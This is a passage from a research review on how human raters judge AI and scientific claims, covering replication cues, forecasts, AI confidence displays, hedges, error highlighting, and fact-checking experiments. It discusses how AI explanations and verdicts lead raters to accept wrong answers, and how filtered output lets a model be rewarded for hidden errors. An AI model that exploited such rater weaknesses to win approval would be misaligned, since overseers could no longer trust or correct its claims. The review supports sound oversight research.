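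*The Language of Non Replicable Research* (2024) analysed the text of papers and raises the possibility that researchers whose findings fail to replicate try harder to persuade their readers. If so, persuasive writing is evidence against a finding, and raters who are won over by confident prose will judge the finding too favourably.

### Which cues laypeople notice

A valid cue is useful only if raters respond to it. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) asked people to read invented criminal cases, each with a summary of a false-memory study that favoured the suspect. In both experiments, the summaries varied in sample size (about 10 people or about 1,000). One experiment also varied whether the researchers had preregistered the study, which means publishing their plan in advance. The other also varied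 whether the summary described a first study, a replication or a meta-analysis, which combines many studies. About 90 laypeople and a similar number of people with doctorates completed each experiment.

Larger samples made both laypeople and people with doctorates more confident in the research. Preregistration did not increase either group's confidence. People with doctorates trusted replications and meta-analyses more than first studies, but laypeople did not distinguish between them.

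Raters may lose little by ignoring preregistration. Wiechert and colleagues note that a vague plan does not constrain researchers, and they cite comparisons in which preregistration did not necessarily predict better replication. Ignoring a replication is more serious, because it is much harder to get a successful repeat with fresh data by selecting favorable results. A summary for non-experts should probably say what happened ("a separate team repeated the experiment and found the same effect") instead of relying on the word "replication", though this experiment did not test such wording.

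None of the cues changed participants' judgements of guilt, not even sample size, which had changed their confidence in the research. The participants were not necessarily inconsistent, because a guilty verdict depends on much besides one study. But a developer who measures only how reliable a summary looks to raters may miss that it leaves the raters' decisions unchanged.

### Forecasts as evidence summaries

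Since no single cue is good enough, a developer might show raters a forecast that combines several. SCORE tested two ways to collect forecasts from people. The repliCATS project had groups discuss each claim in a structured way before judging it. Replication Markets ran prediction markets, in which people trade on whether a finding will replicate and the price serves as the forecast. Their forecasts had success rates of 76% and 78%, respectively.

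Both figures use the metric that performed best for each method, so they somewhat overstate accuracy. They still compare well with the 51% someone would score by predicting that every paper would fail. The raters mostly had some training, and they had time to discuss or research each claim.

But expertise may matter less than the procedure. Marcoci and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, had groups assess papers rushed out during the pandemic through structured discussion, and then replicated 29 of the claims. Beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and more experienced participants 61%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

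If a forecast is right 78% of the time for both true and false claims, a favourable forecast has a likelihood ratio of 0.78 / 0.22, or about 3.5. When half of the claims are true, as in SCORE, a claim with a favourable forecast has a 78% chance of being true. When only one claim in ten is true, that chance is 28%. A developer who applies a credibility score from published science to an AI system's claims therefore needs to know how often those claims are true before telling raters what the score means.

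### Could an AI system supply the score?

Human forecasts are slow and expensive, and AI systems produce far more claims than people can discuss. SCORE commissioned three automated methods: a prediction market with software traders, a system that mapped the content and arguments of papers, and one that combined several interpretable features. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that none was consistently effective. The systems matched the general distribution of human judgements modestly well but did not distinguish replicable claims from the rest.

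They had designed the systems to predict human experts' assessments. Since the human forecasts were fairly accurate, a system that imitated them perfectly would have been fairly accurate too. A loose imitation can match how optimistic people are overall but miss which claims they doubt, and a rater would benefit only from knowing which claims they doubt. The result is also a reason to be cautious about the 70% that Altmejd and colleagues achieved, because the SCORE papers covered many more fields than laboratory experiments in psychology and economics.

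More recent language models do better at ranking claims, at least in biology. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 96,000 hypotheses with known answers, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments, including effect sizes and p-values, and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an AUC of 0.74 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 0.75, close to the figure for the replication models.

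The stated probabilities were much less useful than the rankings. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false); lower is better. Half of the hypotheses were true, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Neither model did significantly better than that, because both gave probabilities that were too low overall. They also changed their odds in response to individual results by more than the outcomes justified, and the order of the results affected their answers.

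Poor calibration is relatively easy to repair. Using a sample of claims with known answers, a developer can replace each stated probability with the rate at which claims given that probability turned out to be true. Igoe and colleagues found that this brought calibration close to that of models they had trained for the purpose. Their best trained model reached a Brier score of 0.18 and an AUC of 0.82. But when they trained it on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, only the calibration carried over. Its probabilities were still sensible on average, but they no longer separated true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses were true in every area.

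A rater could not detect this failure from the score itself, because "70% likely" would look the same whether or not the system can tell which findings in a field will hold up. A developer would have to check the scores against outcomes in each field.

### When the only available check is agreement

Much AI research offers no outcomes to check against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research before anyone has carried them out. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them. Four researchers independently scored each group of three proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, confident after discussion, gave one proposal at least two more points out of five than the other.

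Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general benchmarks.

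The human figure of 77% should also be read with care. Before discussion and filtering, researchers' preferences between proposals written for the same question matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not improve agreement (it was 49% afterwards), but agreement reached 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. The 77% applies to an even more select group of pairs. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for people or models to form a considered opinion.

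Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and measures which version leads to more sales or sign-ups. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, showed pages from 50 such tests to 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience and asked which version had won. They were right 48.5% of the time. Their confident answers were no better, at 49.3%, and a majority vote got 24 of the 50 right.

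Yet the practitioners agreed with one another well beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. By Dooskin's calculation, their 15 opinions contained about as much independent information as two. Panels of AI judges that used different models or instructions also agreed strongly with each other (0.74 to 0.88) but only weakly with the real outcomes (about 0.2). Dooskin's company sells AI predictions of A/B tests and so has an interest in a low human score, but an earlier survey of more than 200 practitioners also found results no better than chance.

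One likely reason professionals failed here, when first-year students could spot doubtful psychology findings, is that professionals had designed the pages. Each new version had already seemed like a good idea to someone who knew the field, so few implausible ones were left to reject. The psychology findings included some that almost nobody believed. Training an AI system on human approval may put raters in the same position as these professionals, because the training removes claims that sound wrong and the remaining claims differ little in plausibility. Showing a rater that ten reviewers or ten AI judges agreed would then increase the rater's confidence without adding much information.

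An AI system can also supply evidence by doing some of the checking instead of giving an opinion. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had language models reanalyse the original data behind 180 published studies. The models produced a usable estimate for 169 and reached the original conclusion in 80% of those, but closely matched the effect size in only 24%. In a subset that human analysts had also examined, the models reached the original conclusion in 95% of studies and the humans in 83%.

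A statement such as "an independent reanalysis reached the same conclusion" gives a rater more specific information than a credibility score. Its usefulness depends on how often the same procedure would confirm a false claim. High agreement with published papers does not measure that rate, but running the procedure on data known to lack the claimed effect (a negative control) would. Even a perfect reanalysis would not fix the selection problem, because a second system that recalculated the average from the same 100 differences would also get 2 points.

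## Experiments in which raters see the AI's own confidence

Replications and panels of forecasters take months, but an AI system can attach a confidence figure to every claim, like the 85% in the running example. Researchers have shown untrained readers an AI's confidence as a number, as a phrase such as "I'm not sure" and as shading over doubtful words. All of these can change how readers behave, but only some of the experiments found better judgements. Whether they improve depends on the task, on what readers can do with a warning and on the quality of the figure.

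### How a system produces a confidence figure

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, a developer can take the highest of the probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the model's confidence. For a short written answer, the developer can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true" as the confidence.

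Both methods work because a single token stands for the whole answer. In ordinary prose, a low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to continue. If a model could word the same correct answer in four equally likely ways, each wording would have a probability of 25%. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from programming. A new variable can have many acceptable names, so any name the model picks will have a low probability without being a mistake. A false statement can also have a high probability, because it can consist entirely of words that usually follow one another.

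A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, but the reply is itself generated text and isn't guaranteed to match how often the model is right. As Villavicencio, Pan and Wang note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), models often remain overconfident when their answers are wrong.

The remaining common method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. This solves the problem of wording, but a model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, so its measured confidence would be 100%.

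A developer can recalibrate any of these figures, as with the biology forecasts in the previous section, but recalibration does not improve their discrimination. If false claims get the same scores as true ones, relabelling the scores will not separate them.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Most people who use a language model see its prose but not its internal probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information people lose as a result. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States, showed each person 40 questions with an AI's answer to each, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions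 on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right. They measured model confidence by token probabilities, which earlier work had found more accurate than the models' self-reports.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 others read explanations that the researchers had varied by stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and by length (long, short or a single sentence with no reasons).

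Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration by sorting the answers into groups according to the probability that a reader or model gave them, then comparing that probability with the share of correct answers in the group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × |average confidence − share correct|

They measured discrimination by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column of the table covers the cases in the second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence.

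| Measure | AI model | Model's own probabilities | Readers of default explanations | Readers of matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUC | GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With default explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and they greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than other readers. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the explanations conveyed little of that information.

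Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentence, and the statistical test favoured no difference. Readers apparently took length as a sign of quality. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training contributes, because raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, and models trained on those preferences explain at length whether or not the answer is right. Another possible cause is that once a model has written an answer, it produces whatever text best fits that answer.

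### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The gain in the last column comes from a simulation, not a trial in which every reader saw wording matched to the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements from the second experiment where the phrase fitted the model's probability. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as fitting up to 65%, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that. They chose these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still better than the 0.59 for default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, produced similar gains.

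Asking a model to sound unsure can also change the substance of its explanation. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When prompted to explain briefly why it was not sure, it gave a bad reason and then recommended a different, wrong option. A developer can avoid this by showing the confidence in a separate field and leaving the explanation unchanged.

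Better discrimination did not help participants choose better answers. After judging each multiple-choice answer, they answered the question themselves, and they were right about as often as the AI (51% against 52% with GPT-3.5, both experiments combined). Matched wording did not improve their accuracy. If the AI has 40% confidence in option A, the other three options have a 20% chance each for someone who knows nothing about the subject, so A is still the best choice. Participants kept the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right in 39% of those cases.

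A rater who only has to accept or reject a claim doesn't need to know the correct answer. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, it is probably wrong, and the rater can reject it. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width and half of the answers are correct, a rater can get at most 56% of verdicts right with an AUC of 0.59 and 64% with an AUC of 0.69. The model's own probabilities, with an AUC of 0.75, would allow 68%. The improvement from 0.59 to 0.69 didn't help with answering exam questions, but it would raise a rater's maximum accuracy by about eight percentage points.

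These models are several generations old, and the gap between what a model's probabilities convey and what its explanations convey could be wider or narrower in current models. The effect of length is more likely to persist because it reflects how people read.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Participants in the simulation benefited because the hedges appeared when confidence was low. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges that were unrelated to whether the answer was right. They gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource they liked. Most participants also saw AI answers, half of them wrong, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. In two of the groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a hedge.

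| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| Half of answers hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") | 75% | 73% |
| Half of answers hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but…") | 78% | 68% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine points. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. Greater scepticism alone would explain some of the gain, because people who saw no hedges agreed far too readily with an AI that was wrong half the time. But if participants had become more sceptical without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, accuracy would have risen only to about 67%, according to a calculation that treats each group as a single rater.

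Participants could not use random hedges to identify wrong answers, so the rest of the gain must have come from how they responded to the hedges. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Yet they were about equally accurate on both kinds (76% and 74%), which suggests that seeing a few hedges made them more cautious about all of the system's answers. They also became less willing to use the system again.

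The benefit therefore depended on the AI being unreliable and on people being able to look up the answers. Participants without the AI were right 74% of the time, and nearly all of them searched the internet. The hedges did little more than return people to that accuracy. If the AI were right nine times out of ten, or if no search could settle the claim, the same wariness might lead raters to reject correct answers.

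The exact phrase matters a great deal too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different openings, in a simulated trivia task:

| Opening of the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
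| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

People treated "not 100% sure" as a reason to disregard the answer, although someone who says it might be 95% sure. They relied on the neutral "I would answer it's" as often as on "fairly sure". If people read a plain statement as a fairly confident one, a system that never hedges still conveys a level of confidence. As with "very likely" in climate reports, readers may not take a phrase to mean what the writer intended, so a developer could measure how people respond to each phrase and match phrases to probabilities accordingly.

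### A score for the answer, for each step or for each word

A single confidence score for a long answer doesn't show which sentences are reliable and which may be wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed scores help. Their 192 participants were online workers in the United States, nearly all with at least a bachelor's degree and none in medical jobs. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of written answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were right and four wrong. Participants could open the links in the answers or search the web.

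One group of 48 people saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a bar under each answer with the model's reported uncertainty about the whole answer, as a percentage. A third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw individual words shaded red according to their token probabilities.

The table gives the share of answers that each group accepted. You can calculate d′ and c, introduced in the opening section, from these shares if you treat each group as one rater.

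| Uncertainty shown | Accepted when AI was right | Accepted when AI was wrong | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% | 1.02 | −0.69 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and there was no reliable sign that any display helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Like the persuasive summary described earlier, word-level shading led participants to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong.

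Token probabilities are a poor guide to errors in prose, for the reasons given above, and some participants called the shading distracting. Readers may also have assumed that the unshaded words were correct. A fluent wrong answer contains many words that the model could easily predict, so a display that marks only unpredictable words leaves much of the error unmarked.

The step-by-step diagram had a different effect, as participants who saw it checked less. They clicked on a source for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They also became less confident in their own answers. The diagram seems to have replaced outside checking, and one participant said the tool had already summarised the key information. But participants did not entirely ignore the warnings, since they searched more often when the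 AI was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%). The reduced checking did not noticeably lower accuracy, perhaps because checking had not helped much to begin with. Another participant reported verifying everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that overconfident scores may explain the lack of improvement, but that doesn't fit the whole-answer scores very well. The bar showed uncertainty of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% on the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% on three of the right ones. The wrong answer had the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 possible pairings of a wrong answer with one of these right answers. Someone who rejected every answer with more than 50% uncertainty would have judged five of these seven correctly, or 71%. The questions were yes-or-no, so rejecting one answer meant choosing the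 other. The participants, who saw the same numbers and also had a search engine, got 62%.

Seven questions are far too few to establish how good the scores were, but the results suggest that much of the loss came from how participants interpreted or used the scores. Nobody had told them how often the AI was right at a given score. Several said they did not understand where the numbers came from, and "87% uncertainty" does not obviously mean a 13% chance of being correct. People in earlier experiments similarly noticed that a statistic had a range but paid little attention to its width. A line such as "answers with this score are right about one time in eight" might have helped more than finer detail, though this experiment did not include one.

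The three displays differed in scoring method and graphic as well as level of detail, because the researchers wanted to test realistic versions. The experiment therefore compares three complete designs, and it cannot show that word-level marks would fail with a better scoring method.

### Marking, hiding or blurring doubtful content

Vasconcelos and colleagues had 30 programmers correct code written by an AI model and tested two ways of highlighting tokens in it. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probabilities gave no benefit over plain code. Highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to change helped them work faster and make more targeted edits. In one case, the first method highlighted a correct function name, while the second highlighted a "1" that should have been "−1".

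The researchers based the better marks, however, on the changes nine other programmers made when asked to correct the same code. The experiment therefore shows that marks help when they point to the actual mistakes, but a developer would still need a way to find the mistakes in new code. The participants could also recognise and repair an error once they were looking at it, which an untrained rater often cannot do.

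Even accurate marks can fail with other readers. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong. Human fact-checkers had already labelled every fact, so the marks were not estimates. Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could use a link to Wikipedia.

| Treatment of the false content | Statements judged correctly |
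|---|---|
| Unmarked | 78% |
| Highlighted in orange | 66% |
| Unmarked, with the true content highlighted in blue | 78% |
| Removed, leaving "[..]" | 86% |
| Replaced by something vaguer but true | 90% |

Highlighting the errors gave the worst result. It was significantly worse than removing or blurring them, but not significantly worse than leaving the text unmarked. Readers who saw the highlights opened the Wikipedia link for 37% of the biographies, compared with 58% for readers of unmarked text. That difference was not significant either, but it resembles the drop in outside checking with the step-by-step diagram.

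Removal succeeded partly because of the experiment's design. The system kept or removed facts according to the fact-checkers' labels, so every fact left in the text was true. When participants had to judge a false statement, they could notice that it was missing from the biography. A system that used a model's own estimates would delete some true facts and keep some false ones, without showing readers which. Do and Geyer leave that case to future research.

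Hiding false sentences is also questionable when the purpose is to rate the AI, although it helps a reader who only wants an accurate biography. If a developer filters the text before a rater sees it, then uses the rating to train the model that wrote the original, the rater can't penalise the errors and the model is rewarded despite having made them. This objection doesn't apply if the model itself learns to write the vaguer, true version.

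A newer design adds the reason for each warning. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 18 students and other young adults check long answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a limit of five checks per answer. With one interface, participants saw a label of low, medium or high support beside every sentence. With the other, they saw a ranked list of specific points to check, what might be wrong with each and how to find out. Both interfaces used the same statistical correction to turn the model's signals into probabilities.

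With plain labels, participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on points that contained no error, because the labels marked so many sentences that participants still had to decide where to start. With the ranked list, they used 0.13 and finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their final judgements were right 72.5% of the time with the list and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few participants this difference was not significant. Some participants also said the list fragmented their reading, and one admitted to reading the unmarked text less carefully, which would have made any errors the system failed to list easier to miss.

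### When a confidence figure helps

A rater can take a confidence figure at face value only if it is calibrated. Kim and colleagues cite a music recommender experiment by Radensky's team in which accurate confidence signals increased trust the most without encouraging over-reliance. But calibration is not enough, because a system can be perfectly calibrated while giving every claim the same figure, which doesn't help a rater decide which claims to reject.

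The figures also need to vary from claim to claim, and they tend to vary more in experiments than they otherwise would. Steyvers and colleagues chose trivia questions on which GPT-4o mini's confidence was spread evenly. It got 63% of those right, and 85% of a larger sample of 5,000. A rater who accepted every answer would match those accuracies. If model confidence again follows bell curves, an ideal rater who saw it could raise accuracy to about 73% on the selected questions, but only to about 87.5% on the larger sample, even though the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones slightly better there (an AUC of 0.85 instead of 0.78). When most claims are true, few scores are low enough to justify rejecting a claim outright.

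It also matters what a rater can do about a low score. The programmers could repair the code and Kim's participants could search the internet, but the people answering exam questions had nothing better than the AI's answer to rely on. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, similarly found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. An untrained rater judging a capable system's technical claims will usually be the weaker of the two, so overruling the AI on a hunch is likely to do harm.

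Such a rater can still pass a doubtful claim to somebody else. In the larger trivia sample, by the same approximation, the fifth of answers with the lowest confidence would contain about 62% of the errors. A developer who sent that fifth to experts would catch about three times as many errors as by sending a random fifth. The AI's confidence is therefore far more useful for deciding which claims need an expert than for helping an untrained rater judge them. Referring claims to experts requires a rating form with a third option besides "accept" and "reject", and experts with time to review them.

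## Experiments comparing quoted evidence with AI explanations and verdicts

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both using an AI system's confidence to decide which claims go to a person and what to show that person. Their AI fact-checker kept the claims it was confident about and passed the doubtful ones to online workers, who saw different parts of its output: quotes from web pages, its reasoning, or its verdict of true or false. Quotes were the safer kind of help, mainly because they did no harm when the AI was wrong.

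### The Google DeepMind experiment

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate factual claims, searched the web for each, picked out the most relevant quotes, explained what they implied and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. Software checked that every quote appeared word for word in the search results. The team ran the system 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the system's confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

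The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the average unassisted worker judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted workers was right 71.3% of the time.

Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 workers each, then rated doubtful sentences, and all of them could search the web. One group had no AI help, one saw the AI's search results, and one saw those results plus quotes the AI had selected. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two AI arguments side by side, one for the sentence being accurate and one against. The groups with AI help read several warnings that the AI could be wrong.

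The table shows results on the 280 sentences for the three most instructive groups. "AI right" means the AI's verdict on the sentence was correct, whether or not raters saw the verdict.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

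(One caption in the paper puts the overall accuracy of unassisted raters at 69.3%, but the 67.3% given elsewhere fits the breakdown. The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Quotes were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy by more than chance could easily explain. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than random guessing. Raters still over-relied on the AI when they also saw its confidence, and did so to some extent when they saw a verdict and confidence score without reasoning. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the drop could be due to chance.

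Neither warnings nor bonus pay solved the problem. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than raters who were offered the same bonus but had no help.

Search results alone made no difference, so the benefit seems to have come from the AI picking a few relevant sentences out of them. The two opposing outputs did not help either (64.9%). They contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and raters may have ignored them.

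The overall gain from quotes is less certain than the harm from verdicts. The gain had a p-value of 0.023 and was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group. If none of the displays had an effect, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value that low about 19% of the time. Quotes also did not significantly outperform the display with reasoning and verdict overall. The over-reliance on verdicts with reasoning had a p-value below 0.001 both with and without the confidence score.

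### When copying the AI looks like an improvement

Which display gives the higher accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is that share, and raters respond as they did on the 280 sentences, their accuracy in percent is

with quotes: 79.3*p* + 64.0(1 − *p*)

with quotes, reasoning and verdict: 86*p* + 45(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is about 74%. Over all 1,918 sentences the AI was right 87.7% of the time, so the display with the verdict would score higher, at about 81% against 77%. (These figures are rough because raters may behave differently on easier sentences.) A developer who tested the displays on a representative sample could therefore conclude that verdicts help more.

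That conclusion overlooks that raters are useful only for correcting the AI's mistakes. Both figures are below the 87.7% that the developer would get by accepting every AI verdict without raters. Raters who see the verdict score higher largely because they agree with it more often, and in doing so they give up those corrections.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up involving one of the same researchers, found this pattern across other kinds of work. The team collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possible lies by AI systems and plans that might be unsafe. One form of help listed up to three candidate answers from a model, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to give raters less cause to favour its first choice. Another form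 split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers for which the model had high confidence.

| Share of items judged correctly | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers: all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Candidate answers: items the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Pre-filled subtasks: all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Pre-filled subtasks: items the model got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

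Overall accuracy barely changed, but the share of the model's errors that people corrected fell by at least two fifths. Offering alternative answers did little to prevent this. One set of questions asked whether a model was lying. When the model's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time, even though the model's first choice wasn't marked. Presumably the wrong answer came with a better-sounding reason or matched what raters already thought.

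Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons between conditions as observational, so some of the difference in results may come from who took part in each condition. They did not test quotes without answers, though they call this a promising place to start.

### The 91.3% result and the effect of practice

Quotes worked best, so Jain and colleagues ran that condition again with more workers to get several ratings per sentence. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. They then accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence exceeded 62% and used the majority vote for the rest. This combination was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

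It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the quotes. The researchers opened the new round to everyone who had taken part before, so many raters had experience, while the 89.3% figure for raters without quotes came from the first round. A later round (T3 in the paper) gives a fairer comparison because raters with and without help worked at the same time and came from the same, more practised pool.

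| Who rated the 280 doubtful sentences | Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| The AI itself | 87.7% |
| Raters without help, first round | 89.3% |
| Raters with quotes, second round, some practised | 91.3% |
| Practised raters without help | 90.3% |
| Practised raters with quotes | 90.5% |
| Practised raters with quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Quotes gave practised raters no measurable benefit, and the complete AI output lowered their individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Sending doubtful sentences to people still helped in every round, but practice probably explains much of the 91.3% figure. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they report the results, which slightly inflates all the combined figures.

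These raters had learned how to check a sentence, including what to search for and when to stop, without becoming experts in its subject. Quotes may help new raters because the AI has done the searching, while practised raters can find much the same passages alone. If so, the benefit could last longer for technical claims, where non-experts may not know which words to search for. But non-experts may also not understand a passage that only an expert would think to look for, and sentences about lakes and strawberries don't test that.

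### Explanations written to defend the answer

Raters in the DeepMind experiment could look for evidence anywhere on the web. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, gave raters a fixed source and asked whether an AI had reported it correctly. Their 162 participants, all in the United States, checked answers taken from three news articles about research on threatened animals. Each article had five answers, such as the study's location and main finding.

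The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had the same model write plausible wrong ones and used these for 30% of the answers shown. For example, one article reported that leaving food out for predators reduced the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer instead gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, chosen by an ordinary word-matching program. The rest saw an explanation written by a language model. The first three rows of the table are the researchers' figures. The others follow from them, because if 30% of answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted must equal

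(acceptance rate − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Correct answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| c | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.16 |

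Raters who read explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, three times as many as those who read paragraphs. They were also faster, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so a comparison of speed and accuracy alone might have favored the explanations.

The last two rows treat each group as a single rater. Discrimination (d′) was similar in all three groups, but the explanations, like the persuasive summary in the opening section, shifted response bias (c) far towards acceptance. Accuracy held up only because most of the answers were correct. If half had been wrong and raters had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 82% with either the article or the paragraphs, and 69% with explanations.

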